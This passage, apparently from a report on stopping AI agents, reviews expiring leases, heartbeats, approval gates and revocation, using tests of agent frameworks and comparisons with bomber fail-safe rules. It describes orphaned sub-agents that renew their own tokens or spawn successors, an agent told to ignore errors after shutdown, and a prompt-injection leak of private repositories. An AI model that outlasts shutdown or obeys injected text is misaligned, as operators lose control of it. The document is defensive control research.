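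When a permission expires, nobody has to send a message to revoke it. Services that check the permission will refuse the sub-agent, even if nobody remembers that it exists. Reid and colleagues' second remedy, a time limit on each agent's life, works this way. Their third, a cap on the number of sub-agents and the resources they can use, limits the damage before the time runs out. They also write that real-world data on agent failures are scarce, so it is hard to know how often orphaned sub-agents cause harm.

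Expiry can also back up a stop message. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the operator's system sends a *revocation*, an order withdrawing the agent's authority early, to every organisation it can reach. An organisation that never receives the revocation will still stop trusting the agent when the agent's credential expires. The credential's lifetime therefore limits how long anyone can rely on it by mistake.

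### Leases

Computer scientists have used expiring permissions for decades. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, designed them for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A local copy saves time but becomes out of date if someone changes the original. Their server therefore gives the computer a *lease*, a guarantee that for a fixed term, such as ten seconds, the file will not be changed without the computer's approval.

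Before using its copy of the file, the computer checks that its lease is still valid, and requests a new one if it is not. When someone wants to change the file, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If one does not respond, the server waits for that lease to expire and then makes the change. The server does not need to determine whether that computer has crashed or only lost its connection.

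For system files that many computers share, Gray and Cheriton suggested dropping the request for approval as well. The server regularly broadcasts a renewal covering these files. To change one, it leaves that file out of the next broadcast and waits for the old leases to expire. An operator could likewise withdraw an AI agent's authority by not renewing it.

Gray and Cheriton tested leases on a record of one computer's file use while it rebuilt part of an experimental operating system. With ten-second leases, the server handled about a tenth as many messages to keep copies correct as it would have with no leases, and longer leases saved little more. This suggests that short leases can require few messages. The test measured only efficiency, and because it used one computer, it could not include conflicts over shared files.

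Leases depend on clocks. A leaseholder whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease that has already expired by the server's clock. A fast clock is safer, because it only makes the leaseholder stop early and request a renewal.

In Gray and Cheriton's design, the leaseholder checks whether its own lease has expired. This is reasonable for a file system but risky for an AI agent that might ignore the deadline. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that instructions and training cannot reliably enforce a stop, so stopping must depend on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. The services that an agent uses should therefore check its lease.

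It also matters who grants the renewals. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes tokens that last five minutes by default. An agent with a longer task renews its own token, up to a set number of times. If the renewal service did not check that the coordinator was still running, an orphaned sub-agent could keep renewing until it reached the limit. With 11 renewals allowed, it could keep its access for an hour.

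### How long work can outlast a dead coordinator

Suppose a coordinator supervises several sub-agents, and each of them supervises sub-agents of its own. In this invented example, every lease lasts 60 seconds, and each agent renews the leases of those directly below it every 20 seconds. The coordinator then crashes.

The first-level sub-agents have 40 to 60 seconds left, depending on how recently the coordinator renewed their leases. Until their authority expires, they keep renewing the leases of the second-level sub-agents.

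If a child's lease can't outlive its parent's, every sub-agent stops within 60 seconds of the crash. If it can, a first-level sub-agent can grant a full 60-second lease just before its own runs out, so a second-level sub-agent can keep working for up to 120 seconds after the crash. With five levels of sub-agents, the limit would be 60 seconds under the first rule and 300 under the second. If sub-agents can also create new ones under the second rule, each could start a successor just before expiring, and the work might never end, even though no single lease lasts more than a minute.

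The first rule also has a drawback, because lower levels get shorter leases. If a second-level sub-agent is renewed 19 seconds after its parent, its lease lasts only 41 seconds. With the same delay at each step, the third level gets 22 seconds and the fourth gets 3, so the fourth level's lease expires long before the next renewal. Agents can avoid this by renewing the leases below them as soon as their own are renewed.

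### Heartbeats that a service can check

Deochake's scheme makes every sub-agent's authority depend on a *heartbeat*, a regular signal whose absence is a reason to stop. Every ten seconds, the parent agent uses a secret key to sign a short message containing the current time period. A sub-agent that wants to use a service sends its own signed proof together with the latest heartbeat. The service checks both signatures and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old by the service's own clock.

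The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, which lets it check signatures but not make them. It does not have to contact a central authority, and nobody has to tell it that the parent has stopped. With these settings, a sub-agent loses access at most 40 seconds, plus any clock error, after its parent was last active.

Deochake tested the scheme on agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. In one test, five sub-agents were using software tools when Deochake killed their coordinator. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in 45 seconds, and the tokens were still valid for almost another hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls over about 12 seconds and then none. In another test, with 49 agents on four levels, all 48 below the coordinator lost access within 16 seconds. The lower levels kept access no longer than the upper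 ones, as expected if a child's authority cannot outlast its parent's.

The most persuasive test used an uncooperative agent. Deochake instructed a sub-agent to ignore authentication errors and keep going after the coordinator's shutdown. With only a filter on its inputs and outputs, the sub-agent made 20 successful calls. With heartbeats, the check refused all ten of its attempts.

These tests were small, and the scheme's inventor ran them in a sandbox. In one stress test, a sub-agent two levels down kept access for 8.16 seconds, slightly over the stated limit of 8. 48 calls in 12 seconds could do real damage if the tools could delete files or move money.

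Heartbeats do not help anyone notice that a coordinator has gone wrong, because a faulty coordinator keeps sending them until someone shuts it down. If that takes ten minutes, reducing the expiry time from 60 seconds to 40 makes little difference to how long the agents keep their authority.

### Lost renewals and needless halts

A working system can stop because renewals are lost. Suppose the coordinator directly renews each of 100 sub-agents every 20 seconds, and the network loses each renewal with an independent chance of 1 per cent. A renewal that arrives just as the lease ends still counts. The table shows how often sub-agents would halt needlessly.

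| Length of lease | Losses in a row that cause a halt | Needless halts among 100 sub-agents | Longest an orphan can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | about 4,300 a day | 20 seconds |
| 40 seconds | 2 | about 43 a day | 40 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 3 | about 3 a week | 60 seconds |

Shorter leases stop orphans sooner but cause far more needless halts. Renewing more often would reduce those halts. A 20-second lease renewed every five seconds would expire only if four renewals in a row were lost, which would happen about once every two months across all 100 sub-agents. The extra messages would use little bandwidth. Deochake's heartbeats are 168 bytes each, so sending them to 1,000 sub-agents every ten seconds takes about 16 kilobytes a second.

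Deochake also simulated lost heartbeats, with 100 sub-agents and a heartbeat every ten seconds. Services wrongly refused 0.15 per cent of requests when the network lost 10 per cent of heartbeats, and 1.24 per cent when it lost 30 per cent. At 10 per cent loss, most refusals probably came from sub-agents whose first heartbeat was lost, because a sub-agent that had already received one would have to miss four in a row, which has a 0.01 per cent chance. Sending heartbeats by two separate routes cut refusals to 0.01 per cent of requests.

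All these figures hold only if one loss does not make another more likely. In an outage, all messages fail together. In the invented example with 60-second leases, an outage shorter than 40 seconds halts none of the 100 sub-agents, but one longer than 60 seconds halts them all. A two-minute outage each month would cause 100 needless halts, compared with about 13 from scattered losses. Renewing more often would not help, because the outage would block the extra renewals too. An attacker could cause such an outage on purpose, just as the Soviet Union might have jammed SAC's radios.

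Deochake acknowledges that a healthy group of agents would freeze after 40 seconds without heartbeats, and calls this unacceptable for critical work. A parent can prepare heartbeats in advance to cover an outage, but a ten-minute supply could also keep orphaned agents running for ten minutes. Deochake has not tested the scheme on real networks where several data centres fail together.

The case for expiry is strongest when a needless halt would do much less harm than unsupervised work. The same comparison of expected losses favoured the turn-back rule. An agent that writes draft code can usually pause and resume later. Stopping an agent that runs something important may cause large losses, as Blycha and colleagues acknowledge, and they suggest narrowing its powers instead of ending them. For example, an agent that lost contact while managing a cooling system might keep the temperature steady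 but lose the power to change any settings.

### Permission for each action

An agent with a lease can take any action the lease covers until it expires. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every privileged action, especially after a delay, a retry or a handoff to another agent. Permission given at the start of a task may no longer apply when the agent acts on it.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) puts this check in ordinary software outside the AI model. The model proposes an action, and the software allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person to approve. While an action is on hold, the software halts the agent's work and saves its progress. If nobody answers, the action does not happen, but the earlier work is kept. An agent is not allowed to get around a refusal by asking another agent or using a different tool.

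*SUDP* (2026) describes an even narrower kind of permission, for tasks that need a secret such as a password or key. Each approval covers one operation, lasts for a limited time, and is protected against reuse. The agent never receives the key that protects the secrets, so an orphaned agent could not use that key to approve further operations for itself.

Zhu and Wang's work on self-modifying agents shows why someone also has to keep a running total of what agents spend. Suppose an agent allowed to spend 100 units replaces itself with two new versions. If each inherits the old permission, together they can spend 200 without either breaking its own limit. In Zhu and Wang's system, a central record divides the allowance between them, and a checkpoint compares every protected action with that record. If the checkpoint cannot get current information, it blocks the action.

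The researchers ran 32 test decisions in each of two versions of the system. The system gave the expected answer all 64 times, allowing 28 requests and refusing 36. This shows that the software followed its rules in the cases the researchers chose. The software does not protect against actions that bypass the checkpoint.

In Deochake's tests with real agents, automatically checking every tool call added only 0.7 per cent to the total running time. Asking a person each time is much slower, and Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who face constant requests start approving them by reflex. They suggest letting software decide on low-risk actions that someone can undo, and having people review the rest.

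### Authority that depends on current evidence

A heartbeat shows that the coordinator is still running, but not that it is still safe to let the agents act. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes giving agents only as much authority as the current evidence supports. The person or organisation in charge first sets an upper limit on what the agent may ever do. Evidence such as test results then supports claims about what the agent can do safely. Each piece of evidence counts only while it is valid and present conditions resemble those in which it was collected.

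Software works out the agent's current powers from the remaining evidence and the owner's policy, and raises a version number whenever those powers change. A checkpoint close to where actions take effect compares each action's version number with the current one and refuses any action whose number is out of date.

Shajari gives the example of an agent that trades shares. Tests in fairly calm markets have shown that it can trade safely on its own. It gets permission under version 41 for an order, which then waits in a queue. The market becomes turbulent, so the old tests no longer apply, and the software cuts the agent's trading limit and moves to version 42. The checkpoint refuses the order because it still carries version 41, even though neither the agent nor anyone's policy has changed.

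The agent does not get the authority without suitable evidence. Shajari tested this rule with a simulated stockbroker, and also tested cases in which the agent's powers shrank, recovered or went out of date while an action was waiting. The tests covered only trading, and Shajari does not claim they show that the method prevents harm in general.

This approach could catch a problem that heartbeats miss, because authority can shrink while every agent is running normally. But the designers have to decide in advance which conditions matter. If they never thought to record that the test results applied only to a calm market, turbulence would not reduce the agent's powers.

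### Licences for AI chips

Some proposals would apply the same rule to the chips that run AI. A chip would work at full speed only while it held a valid licence, signed by its manufacturer or a government, that its owner had to renew regularly. The chip would check the signature and expiry date itself, so an owner could not keep it running by disconnecting it from the internet. Such licences would mainly control who can use large amounts of computing power. A month-long licence would not stop a sub-agent that had been orphaned for an hour. Licences would also create a shared point of failure, since every chip would eventually stop if the licensing authority could not issue renewals. Blycha and colleagues propose a similar system for robots and other physical devices, in which special hardware enforces each device's legal limits. Under their proposal, a device that is out of contact loses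 its authority at limits set beforehand.

### Whether anyone has compared agents with bombers

No published work found so far compares expiring authority for AI agents with SAC's turn-back rule, though some may exist. The designers of these mechanisms drew on other fields. Gray and Cheriton built on earlier file systems, and Deochake built on leases, digital certificates and methods for detecting when a computer has failed.

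*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) comes fairly close to making this case. It cites the 1979 false alarm to argue that people should stay in control, but not that an agent's authority should expire. An online case study, *Nuclear Launch Authority*, treats nuclear command as an example of delegation and describes the Soviet Perimeter system.

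## The objection that stopping an agent does not stop its effects

A bomber that turned back at its fail-safe point had burned fuel and tired its crew, but it had not dropped any bombs. An AI agent that stops halfway through a task may already have sent emails, charged cards, deleted files or started other work that continues after it stops. Letting the agent's authority expire prevents only the effects that have not happened yet, and only if something checks that authority before they happen.

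### The commit point

Many of an agent's actions, like a missile launch, have a commit point after which the agent cannot call them back. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) gives the examples of handing an email over for delivery and sending the request that takes a customer's money. An agent can abandon the action before that point without anyone outside noticing, but afterwards it can only take a new action, such as a refund, which may not put everything right.

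A bomber's commit point was the release of its bombs, and SAC put the fail-safe point well before it. An agent may pass its first commit point within a second of starting work and hundreds more after that. If it is refunding 200 customers and loses its authority after the first 120, those refunds stand. A single turning-back point for the whole task would come too late for most of the refunds.

The permission behind an action can also go out of date before the commit point, as it did for the share order in Shajari's example. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar case, in which someone withdraws approval or the recipient's address changes while a report is waiting in a queue.

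### Stop controls in six agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents on a *framework*, software that runs the model's tool calls and keeps track of the task. Most frameworks let a person approve an action before it happens, cancel a run or set a time limit. Khan argues that people who use these controls reasonably expect four things:

- While a run waits for approval, no action that needs approval happens.
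- A rejected action never happens.
- When a run resumes after a pause, no action happens twice.
- Once the user has learned that a run was cancelled or timed out, nothing more happens.

The frameworks' developers do not formally promise all this. Khan infers it from the names of the controls, the documentation and the advice practitioners give each other.

Khan tested the controls without any AI model, so a failure had to come from the framework. Each test was a tiny program in which ordinary functions stood in for the agent's actions, and each action wrote a line to a log at its commit point. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure.

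| Framework | Action during an approval pause | Action repeated after resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No such pause | Not tested | Yes | Yes |

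The approval failure occurs when an agent takes two actions in the same step. Suppose it requests a person's approval to close an account and also emails the customer to say that the account is closed. The framework pauses the branch that requested approval, but the other branch still sends the email, so the customer is told the account is closed even if the person refuses. In every failing test, the second action finished before the framework could accept an answer, so a faster reviewer could not have prevented it. CrewAI avoided this failure only because it requests feedback after the tool has run.

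Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph, whose pause took effect only between steps. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the pause went ahead, and none of the 694 scheduled for later did.

Resuming caused a different problem. Both versions of LangGraph restart an interrupted step from its beginning, so they repeat any action the step took before the pause and could, for example, charge a customer twice. The frameworks that saved their completed work did not repeat it.

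All six frameworks could report a run as cancelled and then let an action finish. In Python this happened when a tool ran on a separate thread, which the framework could not interrupt. Three frameworks stopped cleanly when Khan wrote the same tool in a form that Python can interrupt. So a developer could stop cancellation from working just by rewriting a tool.

The handling of time limits varied most. CrewAI waited past its deadline for the action to finish before reporting that time had run out. The OpenAI kit rejected time limits on tools that it could not interrupt, which is inconvenient for developers but avoids setting a limit that cannot be enforced. These differences suggest that the failures are avoidable.

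### How often models trigger the failure

The approval failure can happen only when a model requests several actions together. Khan gave models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted how often they requested a harmless lookup together with an action that needed approval. GPT-4o did so in 14 per cent of the runs in which it used the action, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent.

Khan next ran four models on the three tasks most likely to cause trouble, with LangGraph carrying out their plans. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action went ahead while the run was waiting for approval. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek for none.

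Every plan that combined the actions leaked, which was close to inevitable because Khan had put the approval pause on one branch and the risky action on another. The experiment in effect measured how often models produce such plans, on tasks chosen to encourage them.

The models behaved differently in more ordinary work. Khan used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, written by other researchers, for a shop and an airline. Over 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools, the models often looked things up in parallel but mostly made changes one at a time. None of the 71 sets of requests that included an action needing approval also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 sets, while Claude never did.

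Whether an agent requests several changes at once seems to depend heavily on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two obviously separate changes, such as releasing new software and telling the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Jobs with more than one change are fairly common in τ-bench, where the reference solutions to 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks contain at least two.

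GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were already old when Khan tested them, and newer models may combine actions more or less often. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures. Six were about repeated work, two were about cancelled runs that kept going, and five were about frameworks mishandling several approvals at once. Nobody reported that an action had gone ahead while they were still deciding whether to approve it. The fault in the frameworks is therefore well established, but how often it occurs in real use is unknown.

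### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is a small separate program called SoundGate. Before a tool acts on the outside world, it has to send the gate a request that names the run and the action, then wait for the gate to release the action. The gate holds an action that needs approval until someone decides. It refuses any action that a person has rejected, that it has already released, or that comes from a cancelled run.

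The framework can still run ahead of the reviewer, but it can only make requests until the reviewer responds. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with the gate in place, no action leaked. Khan also checked the gate separately on 20 of the τ-bench shop tasks, with every change approved immediately. The gate released all 20 changes that the agent requested and typically added about a thousandth of a second to each.

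The gate therefore makes an agent stop by default at each commit point. Khan also tested a timer that rejected a waiting action after half a second, and a valid approval that arrived later did not reverse the rejection. A tool that cannot reach the gate has to treat the lack of a response as a refusal.

All of this works only if every effect passes through the gate, a condition security engineers call *complete mediation*. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, that tool acts as freely as before. Khan therefore also used the operating system to block tools from making network connections to anything except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error, which someone is likely to notice, instead of sending the payment undetected. Tools that act through shared files or memory need further restrictions.

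Even a simple gate is easy to get wrong. During development, random tests showed that SoundGate could release the same action twice. A later check of every possible sequence of events in a small model of the gate showed that it could also record an action as rejected after releasing it. Khan fixed both faults. But no gate can recall a released action, and a gate can refuse a cancelled run only if the cancellation has reached it.

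### Work that outlives a revoked token

An agent's actions can continue to have effects after the operator has seen every sign that the agent has stopped. In their paper on revocation, Zhu and Wang describe an agent that leaves a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task, gets confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees its process exit. But the message is still in the queue, and whichever program picks it up can turn the reservation into a purchase.

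Credentials can similarly keep working after the agent stops. If the agent used its token to obtain a second one, revoking the first does not necessarily cancel the second. A provider may also check the token only when it prepares an operation, so the operation can still go through after the token is revoked.

Zhu and Wang propose a procedure that starts with a *cut*, in which a central record retires the agent's authority so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each service that can cause a protected effect then puts up a *fence*, a rule to refuse anything that relies on the retired authority. The services cannot all put up their fences at the same instant, so some actions may still go through after the cut. The service has to produce a receipt for each of them.

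The services must also account for messages in transit, because two companies can both truthfully report empty queues while a message is travelling between them. The procedure therefore matches every message sent against a record that someone accepted it, refused it or let it expire.

Zhu and Wang tested their system on 17 cases, and all gave the results they expected. In the most informative ones, a worker program had already scheduled an action when the operator intervened, and it acknowledged the cancellation before the action reached the service. Cancellation alone did not stop the action in either of two cases, and neither did a cut without a fence. With both a cut and a fence, the service rejected the action in both cases, and in two more where the system had restarted or a program was using out-of-date records.

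These tests ran locally, used harmless records in place of real actions, and involved no outside provider. They are good evidence that the fence is what stops the actions, but they do not show that banks, shops or cloud companies would agree to use one.

The system can report that an agent's authority is finished, that it is still active, or, when evidence is missing, that the answer is *indeterminate*. If a supplier's service does not respond, for example, there may be no order waiting there, or there may be one that will go through tomorrow. The operator sees the same thing in both cases, so reporting "stopped" would sometimes be wrong. Waiting longer would not help unless the supplier had guaranteed that old orders expire. Zhu and Wang therefore never count a timeout as success, and both of their test cases with missing evidence came out as indeterminate.

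Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, measured what can go wrong when an operator trusts an acknowledgement that a revocation was received. Eight gateways on cloud servers checked agents' permissions, and two receivers each passed revocations on to four of them. Both receivers acknowledged and stored a revocation, but the researchers had blocked one receiver from passing it on. That receiver's four gateways let through all 112 calls they handled, out of 225 in total, and each of those 112 calls wrote a real file or database record. When the revocation reached every gateway, none of the 225 calls got through.

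The researchers blocked half of the gateways, so about half of the calls were bound to succeed, and the figure doesn't measure how often revocations fail to arrive. They also tested a live agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, which could change its plans as it ran. The agent caused 145 further effects when the revocation was stored but not enforced. When the revocation was enforced, the gateways refused all 31 of the agent's later calls.

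Liu and colleagues point out that no message can reach a gateway that is cut off. Leases avoid this problem but cause some needless halts. Liu and colleagues argue that anyone comparing revocation methods should count those halts as a drawback.

### When halting does more harm than finishing

Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, deleting each original as it goes. When it finishes, it will switch the company's website to the new database. The website works before and after the move, but if the agent's authority runs out after 6,000 records, the website will still be using the old database, which no longer has those 6,000 records.

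Other tasks leave something switched off if the agent stops partway. An agent that disables a building's fire alarm for a test should not lose its authority before it turns the alarm back on. Some agents do ongoing work that never finishes. If an agent restarts a shop's failed servers overnight, halting it at midnight does no harm until a server fails at three, when nobody is awake to restart it.

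Khan gives smaller examples from online services. A shop often reserves money on a customer's card in one request and takes it in another. If the gate releases the first request and a person rejects the second, the money stays reserved. No published experiment found so far measures how much damage halted agents do, so this objection rests mainly on examples like these.

Comparing expected harm shows when the objection succeeds. Suppose 95 of every 100 lost contacts are ordinary network faults, in which the operator would want the work to continue. In the other five, the operator wants the agent to stop, and continuing does 50 units of harm. Before the database move begins, a needless halt does only 1 unit of harm. The expected harm is then 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for stopping and 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 for continuing, so the agent should stop. Halfway through the move, a needless halt might do 20 units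 of harm. The expected harm of stopping rises to 19, while that of continuing is still 2.5, so the agent should continue.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate an important difference from the bombers. SAC could assume that a needless return did roughly the same harm wherever the crew turned round. For an agent, the harm from halting can rise and fall several times within one task, so the better default may change with it.

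One answer is to give the agent safe stopping places. It could copy all the records first and delete the old ones only after the website had switched to the copies. Or it could work in small batches and leave the website usable after each one. The designers have to know which states are safe, and the agent's authority has to last until it reaches one.

That sets a minimum length for the lease. Suppose a batch takes 40 seconds and the coordinator renews the lease every 20 seconds. With a 60-second lease, an agent in contact always has at least 40 seconds left, so it can start a batch at any time and finish it even if contact then breaks. If a batch took two minutes, the lease would have to last at least 140 seconds, and an orphaned agent could run for that long. Breaking the work into smaller batches therefore makes the agent both safer and quicker to stop.

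Another answer is *rollback*, or undoing the unfinished work. Databases do this routinely by keeping a group of changes provisional until all are ready. Rollback is harder when a task involves several companies, because each step then needs its own remedy, such as a refund for a charge. Some steps, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone.

Rollback also requires permissions that the agent has lost by the time it is stopped. The operator could let the agent keep a narrow permission to undo its own changes, but undoing often means deleting things or moving money, and a faulty agent could misuse that permission. It would be safer to have a separate program undo the changes, using a record of what the agent did.

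The operator could also hand the task over to a person or another agent. The replacement must be available and needs an accurate record of what has and hasn't been done. Something must also stop the original agent from resuming and repeating the work. Zhu and Wang's system allows a kind of handover when one agent works for two clients. If one client withdraws, the agent can continue for the other, but only after the system explicitly moves the remaining work to the second client's authority without widening that authority.

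### What unmanned aircraft do when they lose contact

A drone would fall if it simply stopped when it lost its radio link, so its operators decide before the flight what it will do instead. Typically, it flies to a set place and circles while it tries to reconnect, then returns to base or lands. Many small consumer drones fly straight back to where they took off.

This is much like SAC's turn-back rule, except that a computer turns the aircraft round. A safe stop can take a lot of planning. The route home has to avoid hills and other aircraft, and the drone needs enough fuel or battery to get there. A drone that climbs before heading home will clear most trees, but it may hit a bridge if it was flying under one.

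Armed systems also raise the question of whether the weapon may still fire. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets policy for weapons that can act partly or wholly on their own. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 edition.

In the 2012 edition, the Department of Defense set a rule for *semi-autonomous* weapons on unmanned vehicles. These weapons attack only targets that a person has chosen. If communications failed or became unreliable, such a weapon was not allowed to choose and attack new targets by itself. The rule did not forbid an attack on a target that an authorised person had already selected, so losing communications did not necessarily stop an attack.

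An agent could follow a similar rule. If it lost contact while moving customer records, it could finish the current batch but not start another. This would be better for the database than an immediate halt. With a weapon, though, finishing the current step may kill someone, and the operator may have lost contact just before trying to call it off.

The directive's 2023 edition also treats lost contact as a danger. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it repeats the earlier list of possible causes of failure, which includes "communications degradation". It also keeps the definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to a letter from US Senator Gallego (2026), the directive's procedures ensure that weapons "allow for termination". This safeguard differs from stopping automatically when contact is lost,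 because an operator may be able to terminate an attack only while the radio works.

One military argument for letting weapons continue is that an enemy with a jammer could defeat any weapon that stopped whenever it lost contact. Critics saw the same weakness in positive control. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports a belief that autonomous weapons could operate where communications are poor or blocked and older systems might not.

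The policy may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a rapid update of the directive. Gallego wrote to the defence secretary because he worried that the update might weaken testing or human judgement over the use of force. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for revising the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

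### Where the check has to sit

Suppose an agent puts an order in a supplier's queue at noon. Its operator withdraws its authority at 12.01, and the supplier's software picks up the order at 12.05. A check at noon would approve the order. A check inside the agent might not run at 12.05, because the agent might have been shut down. Only a check by the supplier's software just before the purchase could be relied on to refuse the order, and it would need information less than four minutes old.

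The check on whether an agent may continue should therefore run immediately before the commit point, after any queue, in software that the agent cannot alter or bypass. A lease that only the agent's own framework checks is much weaker, because Khan found that frameworks can let actions through after reporting a stop.

Some actions are safe only if the agent finishes them. For these, the check should come before the first step where stopping would leave things worse, and it should confirm that the agent's authority will last until the next safe stopping place. The agent then continues by default until it gets there, as a bomber crew did after passing the fail-safe point with a valid order. Designers should keep this period as short as they can.

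The operator often does not control the software at the commit point. A bank or supplier may be unable or unwilling to check whether the agent still has authority. The operator's last chance to stop the order is then just before it is sent to the supplier's queue. That moment becomes the operator's commit point, even though the purchase may happen minutes or days later.

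## Whether permission to continue can be trusted as it passes between agents

Under stop by default, an agent halts unless it has valid permission to continue. Anyone who can forge that permission, reuse an old one, or use it for something it doesn't cover can keep the agent running. The risk grows when permission passes from a person through several agents.

### What a valid permission has to show

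Suppose an office manager asks a coordinating agent to pay the month's invoices, and the coordinator passes a £400 invoice to a sub-agent. The sub-agent sends a payment request to the bank. Before paying, the bank needs to know who gave the permission, whether it is still current, which task it covers and which agent may use it.

| What the bank fails to check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Who issued the permission | Text hidden in an invoice tells the sub-agent to pay a thief, and the bank pays |
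| Whether it is fresh | The sub-agent sends the same permission again, and the bank pays twice |
| Which task it covers | The sub-agent uses it to pay a different bill for £4,000 |
| Which agent may use it | A thief copies it and uses it from another computer |

An expiry time alone does not guarantee freshness, because someone could use a permission twice before it expires. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google payment system in which the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of one transaction. Other researchers added a rule that each mandate works only once.

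Attackers have already exploited missing checks. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack that began with a message in a public code repository. An agent read the message, followed its instructions and published material from its user's private repositories. The agent's token covered every repository the user could reach, whatever the task. In another case, a self-spreading program stole tokens for publishing software, which worked from any machine, and used them to spread further.

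Such tokens are still common. Ganesan cites a survey of 5,205 open-source programs that connect agents to tools, in which 53 per cent relied on fixed keys or personal tokens. Only 8.5 per cent used OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application limited access to their accounts.

### One permission, from a person to a sub-agent

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth to agents. The manager logs in to an identity service, registers the agent there and signs a *delegation token*, which refers to one record identifying the manager and another identifying the agent. The token can also state the agent's limits, when the permission expires and where to check whether the manager has revoked it. A bank that trusts the identity service can verify all of this before acting.

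Ganesan's design has a rule for passing authority on. An agent may give another agent a narrower permission, but only if its own permission allows this. The new permission cannot add services or actions, or last longer than the original. In the invoice example, the authority might narrow like this:

| | Manager to coordinator | Coordinator to sub-agent | Sub-agent's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Three named suppliers | One of those suppliers | The same supplier |
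| Amount | Up to £5,000 in total | Up to £400 | £400 |
| Task | This month's invoices | Invoice 212 | Invoice 212 |
| Time | Until 6 pm | Until 2.30 pm | Sent at 2.10 pm |
| Can pass it on | Yes, once | No | |

The bank first checks that the manager signed the first permission, that the coordinator named there signed the second, and that the second stays within the limits of the first. It then checks that the right sub-agent signed the request, that the details match, that neither permission has expired, and that nobody has already used this one. If any check fails, the bank does not pay.

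Narrowing each permission does not limit total spending, because the coordinator could give 20 sub-agents £400 each. So someone has to keep a running total, as in Zhu and Wang's system. The design in *Provable Authority* reserves the amount of each payment from a shared limit before issuing a single-use credential for it.

The signatures also cannot show that the coordinator chose well. If it picks the wrong invoice from an approved supplier, every check will pass and the manager could lose up to £5,000, but not everything in the account.

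South and colleagues argue that limits written only in ordinary language are too imprecise to enforce, since a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. They suggest that an AI model translate a person's instructions into exact rules, which that person reviews and ordinary software enforces. Such rules are better at limiting which resources an agent can use than which tasks it can do, because listing the folders an agent may open is easier than defining "draft a financial report".

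### Making sure it is the same agent

Ganesan proposes keeping each agent's signing key in secure hardware controlled by a separate program, so the agent could request a signature but not copy the key. Trusted software, rather than the AI model, would record which service the agent was connected to, so a signature obtained by a fake bank would be useless at the real one. A person would approve risky actions on their own phone or computer, and each approval would cover one action and work only once.

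Nobody has yet built the full system, so Ganesan compared the design with incident reports and judges that it would have blocked three of five recent incidents and limited the damage in the other two. An attacker with administrator control of the machine could defeat the check on which program is requesting a signature.

A key can still identify an agent after the agent has changed. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is approved to write and test code and later acquires a web browser. Zhou's certificates contain a *hash* of the agent's tools, a short value that changes if the tools do. Once the agent has the browser, the hash of its tools no longer matches the one in its certificate, and it loses access until a person or organisation approves it again.

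Zhou tested the system on chains of 5 to 20 agents. It added less than 0.02 per cent in overhead and detected all seven kinds of attack tried, with no false alarms, but its designer chose the attacks. When a tool's code is secret, the hash covers only its public description, so a supplier could change what the tool does without changing the hash.

If an agent can rewrite itself, an operator may later restore a version identical to one whose authority has ended. Zhu and Wang treat the restored version as a new agent, so it does not regain the earlier version's permission or the money that version spent. When one version replaces another, their system retires the old one and activates the new one in a single step, because a crash between two separate steps could leave both able to act.

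They also require independent evidence before a new version can take over, so an agent cannot approve its own successor through several accounts it controls. Their prototype does not verify each caller's stated identity, so their tests show that it applies the inheritance rules correctly but not that it would detect an impostor.

### Withdrawing one permission among several

An agent may have authority from more than one source. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both authorise a records agent, which authorises a fourth agent to send letters. If someone withdraws the scheduling agent's permission, the records agent still has permission from the billing agent.

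Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent keep its authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of permissions still leads back to a trusted source. Let *G* be the whole network of permissions and *e* the one that someone withdraws. The agents that should stop are

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}),

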